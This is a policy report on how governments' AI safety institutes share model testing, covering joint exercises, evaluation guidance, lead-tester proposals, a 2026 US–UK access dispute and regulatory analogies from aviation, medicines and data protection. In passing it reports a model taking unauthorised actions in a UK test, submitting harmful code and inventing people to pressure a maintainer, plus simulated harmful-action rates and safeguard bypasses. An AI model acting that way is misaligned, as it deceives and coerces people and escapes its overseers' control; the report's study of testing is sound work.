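Not every institute that takes part in a joint exercise runs a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to code the role of each of the ten members in each of the three exercises. The US did not take part in the agent exercise, so there were 29 records rather than 30. The institute ran a model in 13 of the 29.

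| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| UK | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| US | Led and ran models | Contributed | Not a participant |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Contributed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
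| France | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Both translated prompts, graded answers and wrote analyses, and Singapore ran and scored Kenya's ten fraud tasks. Adan and colleagues see this as participation without control. They point out that the automated judges did worst in languages whose speakers had little say over the judging, but do not claim that this lack of say caused the poor performance.

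They also caution that "not documented" means only that the reports do not mention a role; the institute may still have had one. All seven gaps in the November 2024 column arise because the pilot report names only the three leading institutes. The documents also do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. Canada is a rich country with its own AI researchers and may simply have agreed to specialise in languages.

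This division of labour is attractive to developers. If one institute runs the model and eight others translate the prompts and grade the answers, governments get evidence in nine languages while the developer supports only one tester. The developer would still have to let that institute share an unreleased model's answers with the others, but this is a smaller concession than opening eight more sets of accounts.

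However, the eight cannot check the run itself. If Singapore alone had tested Llama 3.1 in the pilot and sent the model's answers to the others for grading, they might never have noticed that Singapore had cut some answers short. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise. This requires almost nothing of the developer if the model is open-weight, but it would bring back most of the burden of parallel access if the model is unreleased. As a compromise, two institutes could run the model before launch, and the others could receive the code and the right to repeat the run once the model is on sale.

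### What the Network has agreed on

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It addresses several of the problems that the exercises revealed.

Evaluators should decide in advance what they want to measure and why. They should record the model version, the company hosting the model, the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. They should keep all of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, run several trials of each question, and report a margin of error. They should also compare an automated judge with human graders on a representative sample. Given the Japanese and Kiswahili results, it would make sense for that sample to include every language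 tested, as Adan and colleagues recommend.

Under the guidance, evaluators who compare results should always use the same scoring rules, but they may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. This approach would also make sense for governments. Common scoring would make their results comparable, while separate elicitation would make it less likely that they all miss the same ability.

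Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get better results should not do so on the questions used for the reported score. Otherwise the prompts may fit those questions so well that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The guidance suggests splitting the questions into three sets. With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might use three to get to know the model, 75 to improve the prompts, and the remaining 22 only for the final score.

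But the document does not cover much of what governments test before a launch, including attempts to break safeguards, expert assessments of specialised abilities, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also leaves out how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It does not explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could still draw different conclusions from the same score.

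The guidance also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, and what evaluators with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists further disagreements from the discussions that preceded it, including how flexible a standard report should be and how much information evaluators should share. Members agree that others should, in principle, be able to repeat an evaluation. The Canadian institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. For tests of biological or hacking risks, another government could need that withheld material to replicate the result.

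The network's members do not all want the same things from this work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. These differences could make it much harder to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk, though they need not prevent agreement on how to calculate a margin of error.

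The Network plans to work on agents next. Common methods for testing agents would be more useful to governments than the current guidance, because many of the most worrying results of 2026 came from models that could act by themselves. The methods will also be harder to agree on, because even human graders in the 2025 exercise sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done anything wrong.

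## Letting one government test first: lead-tester arrangements for AI

If one or two well-chosen testers can catch most of what ten would, governments could choose one government as the lead to test a model and share the results with the rest. The others would read the lead's report, decide for themselves what it meant, and test only what the lead had left out. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have long divided work in similar ways.

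In September 2026, the US government insisted on testing American models before Britain did. As in a lead-tester arrangement, one government would go first, but UK AISI was left waiting for the models, with no public sign that the US would share its results instead.

### From the lead's test to everyone else's

Suppose UK AISI leads the testing of a new model and nine other governments rely on its results. Before the developer hands over the model, UK AISI sends the nine a test plan and asks what is missing. Japan might want prompt-injection tests in Japanese, since one model in the Network's exercises was far weaker on these in Japanese than in English. If Japan supplies the prompts, UK AISI can add them to its run with little extra burden on the developer.

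UK AISI then runs the tests and writes a report. Scores alone would not be much use to the nine, who also need at least a sample of the full records and the test conditions, which evaluators should already record under the Network's guidance. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore found its faulty maths score only because the teams compared code and complete answers. The report should also list what UK AISI did not test. Otherwise, a reader who finds nothing about biological weapons cannot tell whether the model passed those tests or UK AISI did not run them.

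A second organisation can check an analysis without repeating the test if the records are good. After AI agents in a UK AISI test took unauthorised actions in July 2026, AISI (2026) investigated why the model had behaved that way, and Anthropic did its own analysis. Another government could study a lead tester's records in the same way, without an account on the developer's systems.

The developer checks the report for trade secrets before UK AISI sends it out. The agreement has to name the recipients in advance, or the lead may have results it cannot legally share. If the developer changes the safeguards afterwards, the lead has to retest the affected parts and send a correction.

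Most of the nine would probably only read and ask questions. One or two might run a gap test, a short test of something the lead could not cover, such as an attack on software that only their hospitals use. A government that doubts a result could repeat that one test.

In the invented figures used so far, ten full testers take up 13,000 hours of a developer's time a year, while one lead and nine readers take up 1,840. Suppose that three of the nine readers also run gap tests, and that each of the three needs 200 hours a year for set-up and 40 hours per model. With six models, they add 3 × (200 + 6 × 40), or 1,320 hours, for a total of 3,160. If all nine run gap tests, the total rises to 5,800 hours, more than two-fifths of the original 13,000.

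### Who should lead

**The developer's home state** is the obvious candidate for lead tester, because the developer has to deal with that government anyway. It also has the most power to act on a bad result, as the US showed in June 2026 when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. For American models, the home state can also draw on nuclear secrets that most other governments lack.

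But a home government has a stake in the company's success, and CAISI's mandate since 2025 has included resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Even if it falsified nothing, CAISI could be slow to tell European officials who rely on its reports about a finding that might lead the EU to restrict the model.

The home-state rule also does not work for Chinese models. The US and the UK tested Kimi K3 themselves, and neither seems likely to accept a Chinese government report instead. A company's nationality can also be unclear. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American parent company.

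**Expertise in a risk** is a better basis for choosing a lead tester if the aim is to find dangers. In the earlier example, ten testers with a shared weakness had a 15% chance of all missing a dangerous ability. One specialist with a 10% chance of missing it would do better than all ten together. The Network's exercises partly followed this pattern, with the UK leading on hacking and Singapore on languages.

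A specialist may have to stop testing, as UK AISI did with its riskiest cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, so each specialist needs a deputy. Some dangers also involve more than one speciality. An agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to obtain the recipe for a toxin is a problem for both the hacking lead and the biology lead, and each might leave it to the other.

**Rotation** gives every institute practice and prevents permanent dependence on one government. When developers release similar models in quick succession, it also gives a second institute, with its own methods, a chance to find abilities that the first missed. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If a different institute had led each time, the next one could have found a missed ability within about 12 weeks, but customers would already have had the earlier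 model by then.

Rotating the lead role works badly if some institutes are much weaker than others, and two of the Network's ten members have no documented record of running a model in its joint exercises. A developer could also launch early to avoid a more demanding lead that was due to take over. Successive leads might use different methods, which would make it hard to tell whether a model had become more dangerous or the tester had become better.

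The table compares the developer's workload under each choice, assuming six models a year, 400 hours of set-up for each lead, 150 hours per model for a full test, and ten hours per model for each reader. Three specialists would each need 60 hours per model, slightly more in total than one generalist, and would read one another's reports.

| Who leads | Set-up | Tests | Readers | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
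| Home state, all year | 400 | 900 | 540 | 1,840 |
| Three specialists | 1,200 | 1,080 | 600 | 2,880 |
| A new lead for each model | 2,400 | 900 | 540 | 3,840 |
| No lead, ten full tests | 4,000 | 9,000 | – | 13,000 |

Every kind of lead-tester arrangement saves the developer most of the work, so governments can choose between them mainly on the quality of the evidence. If they want to rotate the lead, they should do so once a year rather than with each model, because that avoids most of the extra set-up.

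The home state will probably insist on its own test whatever the others agree. The most realistic arrangement is therefore for the home state to test for itself and a second government with strong expertise to test for everyone else. The US and the UK have been close to this for American models since 2024, but they lack a regular report to the other eight members of the Network. The second government can test a model only if the home state lets the developer share it.

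### The American request of September 2026

The US government had begun to control access to new models before it turned to British testers. When it asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, programmes that give selected organisations access to advanced models, also needed the government's approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed.

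On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", but the decision caused private concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*. It also raised fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

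UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so a model's power alone did not determine whether the UK could get access to it.

The next launches came on 22 September, the day President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly understood it to cover the models launched two days earlier. If so, customers could use them before UK AISI could test them.

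A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic appears to have complied, but it is less clear whether OpenAI did.

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and London-based Google DeepMind, so Washington's influence apparently extended to a company based in Britain. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did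 not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times.

The British government thus avoided a public quarrel and got its access back, at least on paper, but it did not get a right to that access. Narayan's plans for the following day included a speech calling for tougher security at AI companies and changes to a cybersecurity bill. As Butcher describes them, those changes would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches but would not oblige developers to submit models for testing.

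### Why Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1

Butcher attributes Anthropic's decision to a White House order. That explanation fits the timing only if the government made its wishes known before 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported them. It may well have done so, since a senior US official told Politico that US policy had been to test first "with every new frontier model". If that is right, either the US finished testing Astra in time for UK AISI to test it, or the policy had exceptions.

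The July incident is another possible explanation. Ticong reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately switched off the developer's cyber safeguards and allowed internet access.

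Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. UK AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Either pause could have kept the institute from running a full hacking test on Mythos 5.1, even without pressure from Washington. But neither fully explains why the institute received no access at all, because it could still have tested the model's alignment or biological safeguards.

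The restriction to American organisations is not a sufficient explanation either, because UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations after a government review.

### British access since the reversal

Anthropic's next major release suggests that British access has resumed in practice. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's review of the system card, published two days later, lists a section on UK AISI's testing in its table of contents (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

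That section is in the part on alignment, and hacking is covered in a separate part. The section is therefore evidence that UK AISI tested how the model behaves, but not that it measured the hacking ability that had worried the US government.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK AISI's access before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Early snapshots |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
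| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested, at least for alignment |

The White House request and its reversal became public 17 days apart. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, with 40 days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. The reversal only permits developers to share their models, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind still decide each time whether to do so, as they did before September.

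### The American security argument

US officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle links the request to growing concern about the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. A model that quickly finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If the US government has it first, it can repair its networks before an attacker learns about the same flaws. Each additional tester before those repairs are finished is one more place from which the model could escape. After the July incident, that worry about UK AISI was no longer only theoretical.

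This is a good argument for a short delay with the most dangerous versions. It is a weaker argument for shutting out a close ally for weeks, because the two countries use much of the same software. If UK AISI found a flaw in a common web browser and reported it, American users would be safer too.

The US could not keep the underlying model to itself, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was available for general use from launch day. According to Anthropic's system card, ordinary users could have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. UK AISI had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and Anthropic's finding would be more reassuring if the institute had been able to use the less protected Mythos 5.1 to look for such a jailbreak.

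In Anthropic's simulations of situations where a model might take harmful actions, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful ones in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI also had reason to check whether the improvement was real, and was well placed to do so, because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in its own environment.

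The private testing organisation METR examined Mythos 5.1 before release, and its findings on the model's ability to automate AI research agreed with Anthropic's. But METR is American, and its work did not replace a British test of hacking or safeguards.

The official also argued that the US should go first "because they're American companies". If that were a general rule, Britain could claim the first look at models built by Google DeepMind in London, and France at those built by Mistral. The US would then sometimes have to wait while an ally repaired its own systems, and Washington seems unlikely to accept a rule with that result.

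### Going first is not the same as leading

According to other outlets, Politico reported that the US would share models with partners after its review. That account did not mention sharing the results. CAISI may have given UK AISI some findings privately, since the two have exchanged findings before. If so, the other eight members of the Network would still not have known what the US had found.

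Without results, the American review did not reduce anyone's work. UK AISI would still have needed to run a full test, so the developer would have supported the same two testers, one after the other.

| | Parallel access | The September request | A lead tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests of one model | Two, at the same time | Two, one after the other | One, plus any gap tests |
| What Britain has while the US tests | Its own results so far | No promised results | A say in the test plan |
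| What Britain has when the US finishes | Both sets of findings | Permission to start | The American report |

A government's claim to test first would need a few written terms to become a lead-tester arrangement. The lead would have to deliver its report by a fixed date before launch and warn of any urgent danger at once. The agreement would also have to let the developer open testing to the next government if the report had not arrived after, say, 15 working days. This would give a lead that wanted to remain the only tester a reason to finish on time.

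Even good terms would not fully protect other governments if the lead tester is also the developer's home government. The US can override a developer's promise with an export control order, as it did in June, and companies that depend on its goodwill have reason to comply with even a request. Other governments therefore need at least one institute outside the US that can run a full test by itself. Britain had one in September, so it could resume testing as soon as its access was restored. A government that had closed its laboratory and relied on American reports would have had to rebuild the laboratory first.

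### Proposals for dividing the work

Well before the dispute, researchers and institutes were considering how to divide the tests. In March 2025, an Oxford policy brief called for clear policies on who evaluates which systems. Such a policy would have helped in September by letting UK AISI know in advance which models to expect and when, though it would still have needed American agreement.

Japan's institute planned early on to draw on evaluations by other institutes, as governments other than the lead tester would do in a lead-tester arrangement. This makes sense for a government that wants to spend its own effort on Japanese-language tests, but it depends on another government having access to the model and permission to share what it finds.

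Two other proposals divide the work of testing a single model. Thurnherr and colleagues would have the EU's AI Office and UK AISI cooperate on models already on the market but work separately on sensitive tests. Adan and colleagues would let every participant in a joint exercise lead at least one part of it. Together, they suggest giving each part of a test its own lead and keeping the sensitive parts with the few institutes that can protect them.

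For a model like Mythos 5.2, the US could lead the tests on nuclear and chemical weapons, where the answers may be classified. The UK could lead the tests on hacking and on attempts to break the safeguards. Both would need the version with fewer safeguards before launch. Singapore could lead the tests on languages, using the version with full safeguards, and could start during a limited release if there was one. The remaining governments would supply prompts and graders, read the three lead testers' reports, and run tests to fill any gaps once the model was on sale.

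The British part of this plan would still depend on Washington's consent, because it requires early access to the less protected model. Singapore's part would be much less exposed to a request like the one in September, because its testers could wait for the launch if necessary and buy access like any other customer.

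## Lead authorities in aviation, medicines, data protection and nuclear licensing

No group of governments has yet run a formal lead-tester arrangement for AI, but regulators of other products have worked with lead authorities for years, and in aviation for decades. An aircraft manufacturer, a drug company or a social network can deal mainly with one authority while others use its work. The American and Canadian nuclear regulators share less, reviewing selected parts of a reactor design together and then licensing reactors separately.

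### Aviation: the state of design

The aviation authority of the country where an aircraft is designed (the state of design) checks the aircraft against its safety rules and certifies it. This is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Other authorities then *validate* the certificate, which means deciding how much of the lead authority's work to examine before approving the aircraft themselves.

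The FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* govern this process between the US and the EU. The current version took effect in November 2023, with an amendment in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

The lead authority first classifies each project as basic or non-basic. Most routine changes are basic, and the second authority accepts many of them without any paperwork of its own. If a basic project needs a certificate, the second authority does no technical work and has 15 working days to issue the certificate for a design change, or 20 for a new type. A new type of aircraft is always non-basic, as is a major change that involves new technology or an exemption from the rules.

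For a non-basic project, the lead authority sends a much larger package. It includes a checklist showing how the aircraft meets each rule, a list of exemptions, a description of every novel feature, the manuals, and the expected customers and delivery dates. The second authority has 30 working days to ask for anything missing. It may then examine the topics that made the project non-basic. This review has no fixed time limit, whereas basic cases have a limit of 15 or 20 days.

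The second authority has to accept the lead's classification. If it thinks the lead has wrongly called a project basic, it can mark the project for a later audit but must follow the lead's decision in the meantime. Other disagreements go from the two project managers to their superiors and finally to a joint oversight board. The procedures provide no outside judge, and when the two sides disagree about what a rule means, the authority whose rule it is prevails.

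The FAA and EASA meant to go further. The ultimate objective in their joint roadmap is for each to fully accept the other's approval when the other is the lead authority, without doing its own technical assessment. The 737 MAX showed what could go wrong as they moved toward that goal.

### Europe's own review of the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to both authorities in June 2012 and received both approvals in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that EASA staff had concentrated on the new features they knew about, such as the engine and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately drawn their attention to MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

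| Date | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | FAA certifies the 737 MAX | EASA validates it |
| 7 November 2018, after the first crash | FAA issues emergency instructions for pilots | EASA adopts them the same day |
| 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash | – | EASA suspends all flights |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the aircraft | – |
| 20 November 2020 | FAA publishes its final approval of the modified aircraft | – |
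| 24 November 2020 | – | EASA publishes its proposed conditions for comment |
| 27 January 2021 | – | EASA lets the aircraft fly again |

After the first crash, EASA still followed the FAA's lead. After the second, it grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, and in April 2019 it told the FAA what it intended to examine for itself. According to EASA (2020), about 20 of its experts worked on the review for some 20 months. They examined the whole flight control system, not only the software that had caused the crashes.

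The review found problems that the original certification had missed. Some wires ran so close together that one failure could have moved the tail surface that controls pitch, and Boeing had to separate them. When EASA's own pilots tested certain failures in a simulator, the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also prohibited a type of precision approach because simulator tests did not fully support it. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) replaced the 2019 ban for foreign airlines on the day European airlines got their permission. This was 68 days after the FAA had published its own permission.

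EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had run its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). A footnote in the agency's report gives one exception. EASA used other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. Even a large regulator that wants to test independently may need the manufacturer's equipment.

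Ky also told the European Parliament that the US–EU agreement had led to less and less EASA involvement in American projects, and promised a more independent role. One result is visible in EASA's list of topics it wants to examine for itself. If a change to an American aircraft touches a listed topic, the project is non-basic, even if the FAA sees nothing unusual in it. In September 2021 EASA added systems that artificially improve an aircraft's stability, such as MCAS. The latest version of the list (EASA, 2025) is 20 pages long.

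Governments that rely on a lead tester for AI could copy this list. A lead's report can only highlight what the lead or the developer thought important, and neither had made the danger of MCAS clear. Nine governments could therefore publish in advance the changes that would lead them to test a model themselves, such as its first use as an always-on agent or a new way of training it to control its written reasoning. The developer would then know before each launch whether to expect more than one tester.

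A second authority's right to conduct its own review can also lead to a trade dispute. In January 2026 the White House threatened to "decertify" aircraft made by Bombardier, a Canadian company, until Transport Canada approved four Gulfstream business jets. President Trump also threatened a 50% tariff. *Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800* (Lynch, 2026) reports that Gulfstream had applied for approval of two of the jets six years earlier. Canada approved all four in February, which let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026).

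The FAA's own approval of two of the jets was still conditional. Medicine Hat News (2026) reported that Gulfstream has until the end of 2026 to prove that the two jets' fuel systems work properly when ice may form in them.

But Canada's concession was limited. The approvals covered only five individual aircraft (McMillin, *Transport Canada Takes 'Rare' Action With Gulfstream Certification*), and for the two older models Canada also listed additional requirements in nine areas (Niles, *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With 'Additional Requirements'*). AvBrief's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700, G800* noted that Transport Canada gave no specific reason for the long wait, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to safety concerns and how much to protecting Bombardier. A validating authority is easier to defend against suspicion of protectionism if it publishes its open questions. Washington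 wanted Transport Canada to finish sooner, and in September it wanted UK AISI to start later. In both cases the foreign authority had to consider American pressure as well as the product.

Aviation regulators have far more time for a review than AI testers do, so the comparison with AI fails on this point. The FAA and EASA had four years and nine months to examine the 737 MAX before they approved it, and EASA spent another 20 months on a second review while the aircraft was grounded. AI testers often get less than the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice, and a 20-month review would end long after customers had moved on to a newer model.

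### Medicines: the reference member state

The EU approves most innovative medicines centrally, but a company that wants to sell a generic drug in eight countries, for example, usually goes through national regulators. It chooses one of the eight as the *reference member state*, which assesses the drug for all of them. If the drug already has a national approval, the other countries consider whether to recognise it (the mutual recognition procedure). If it has none, all eight decide at the same time, using the reference state's assessment (the decentralised procedure). *Mutual recognition procedure and decentralised procedure* (2007), the official guidance, describes the aim of both as easier access to a single market.

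The other states receive the company's full application as well as the reference state's reports, so they can check any part of the assessment, but they have limited time to do so. The table shows the timetable for a decentralised procedure that ends in a dispute.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reference state starts its assessment |
| 70 | It sends a preliminary report to the other states |
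| 100 | The others send their comments |
| 105 | The clock stops while the company answers questions, typically for about three months |
| 120 | The reference state sends a draft report that takes account of the answers |
| 210 | The states must have agreed |
| 217 | The reference state must have referred any dispute to a coordination group of all the national regulators |
| 277 | The coordination group must have agreed |

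Individual regulators publish the same steps for applicants. The Hungarian National Institute of Pharmacy's *DCP-RMS-New application flow chart* (2008) also puts the preliminary report on day 70. *BPG for the Reference Member State* (2006), advice from the coordination group CMD(h), sets the seven days for a referral and makes the reference state responsible for sending everyone the papers, including the objecting state's reasons.

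A state can refuse to accept the assessment only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, a term that the European Commission defines in guidelines. If the coordination group cannot settle the disagreement in 60 days, it goes to the European Medicines Agency under *Placing on the Market* (2007), part of the EU's medicines directive. The agency's scientific committee has another 60 days to give an opinion, and the Commission then makes a decision that binds every state. Meanwhile, the states that accepted the assessment can approve the drug.

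This last rule would be useful for AI. If one of nine governments objected to a lead tester's report, the developer could still use the report with the other eight, and the objector would have to say which serious risk the lead tester had overlooked. A deadline alone would not be enough, because a government could meet it by objecting to everything.

Letting the company choose the lead authority is harder to recommend. Regulators earn fees from the assessments, and a company can look for one that is quick or that it expects to be sympathetic. Other states' right to object limits the damage, and popular regulators cannot accept every application. HMA's *DCP*, on the website of the heads of Europe's medicines agencies, has a common form for companies that want a country to act as the reference state, along with national advice updated in January 2026. If AI developers could choose among ten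 institutes, the least demanding might soon receive the most applications.

### Project Orbis

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis, in which several countries review the same cancer drug application together. The project does not depend on EU law. The FDA's partners are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK.

The FDA coordinates the work and usually selects the drugs. The company applies to the FDA and to whichever partners it chooses, and agrees that they may exchange confidential information. The FDA shares its review documents, and the reviewers discuss the drug in regular calls. Each partner may put its own questions to the company. There are three versions of the procedure:

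- In a regular Orbis, the company applies everywhere within about 30 days, and the countries review and decide at roughly the same time.
- In a modified Orbis, it applies to a partner later, so the reviews overlap but the decisions do not coincide.
- In a report-only Orbis, the FDA has already finished, and the partner receives its completed review.

Under Orbis, which is pure reliance in this report's terms, each country makes its own decision under its own law. It can approve the drug for fewer patients than the FDA did, or not approve it at all. Because the countries don't have to agree, Orbis needs no procedure for resolving disputes.

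The first decisions came in September 2019, when the US, Australia and Canada approved a two-drug combination for womb cancer on the same day. FDA staff published figures for the first year in *Project Orbis: Global Collaborative Review Program* (de Claro and colleagues, 2020). Companies submitted 60 applications for 16 projects, which led to 38 approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies. A partner typically received its application less than three weeks after the FDA did.

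These drugs were probably easier to approve quickly than most, since the FDA picked them for their promise and some partners already had fast procedures. The figures still show that several authorities can use a lead's work before that work is finished. For AI, this suggests sending the other governments the lead's records while it is still testing, with a weekly call for questions. A government that received only the final report might have a day or two before the launch.

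Drugs and AI models differ most in what happens after approval. A tablet has the same ingredients a year later, and the company must file any change to the tablet's composition or manufacture with the regulators. An assessment from Hungary therefore still describes the tablet that patients in Portugal take. An AI developer can change a model or its uses within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra, and nine governments that had relied on one test would then all have an outdated report.

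### Data protection: the lead authority and its critics

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases involving that company. For Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission.

A person in Austria can still complain to the Austrian authority, which passes the case to the Irish authority as lead. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to all the authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead revises its draft, they have two more weeks to look at it. If the lead rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The board has a month, or two in complex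 cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority that thinks a matter is too urgent for the usual procedure can act alone on its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, did so in July 2023 when it banned Meta's behavioural advertising. In October, the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

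Most cases under the GDPR end without a dispute. By November 2023, lead authorities had issued around 1,500 draft decisions, according to the European Commission's 2024 evaluation of the regulation. Other authorities had raised 289 objections. The European Data Protection Board had to settle only nine disputes between 2020 and 2023, but eight of them were about Irish drafts concerning large technology companies. In some of these eight, the board's decision changed the outcome substantially.

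| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's legal basis for advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the US (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the board disagreed with the Irish draft about the law as well as the amount of the fine. The draft had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising, and the board rejected that argument. The board also told the Irish authority to open a further investigation. The authority challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025.

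Critics think the Irish regulator is too close to companies on which the Irish economy depends. The concern grew in 2025, when the government appointed a former Facebook lobbyist as one of the three data protection commissioners. But the pattern of fines may also reflect caution, because the authority has to defend its decisions in court against companies with very large legal budgets. It has also become tougher, or at least closer to its colleagues' views. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft decision.

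Delay has been as serious a problem as leniency. The LinkedIn case began with a complaint in 2018 and took six years. The WhatsApp investigation opened in December 2018, and the other authorities received the draft decision two years later. The objections, the board's decision and the final ruling took a little over eight more months. About three quarters of the time passed before any other authority could object, and until now the GDPR has set no deadline for sharing the draft.

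The EU has since adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. It requires the lead authority to finish an investigation within 15 months, or 12 in a simplified procedure, and allows 12 more months for the most complex cases. The lead must also send the other authorities a summary of the main issues early on, so that they can disagree about the scope before it spends years investigating the wrong issues. The WhatsApp investigation was slightly shorter than the 27-month maximum, so the reform would have made much less difference to that case than to LinkedIn's.

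The Irish cases are a strong argument against letting an AI developer's home government lead without a deadline. They also suggest that other governments should take part from the start, because the lead authority has already decided what to investigate by the time they see a draft. For general-purpose AI models, the EU has avoided the problem by making the Commission the enforcer, wherever a developer has its European office.

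But AI testing has no equivalent of the GDPR's main safeguard. The other European data protection authorities could outvote Ireland's because they all apply the same law and belong to a board whose decisions are binding. If CAISI wrote a lenient report on an OpenAI model, the other nine members of the Network could not make CAISI change it. They could only distrust the report or test the model themselves.

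### Nuclear reactors: joint reviews without a joint licence

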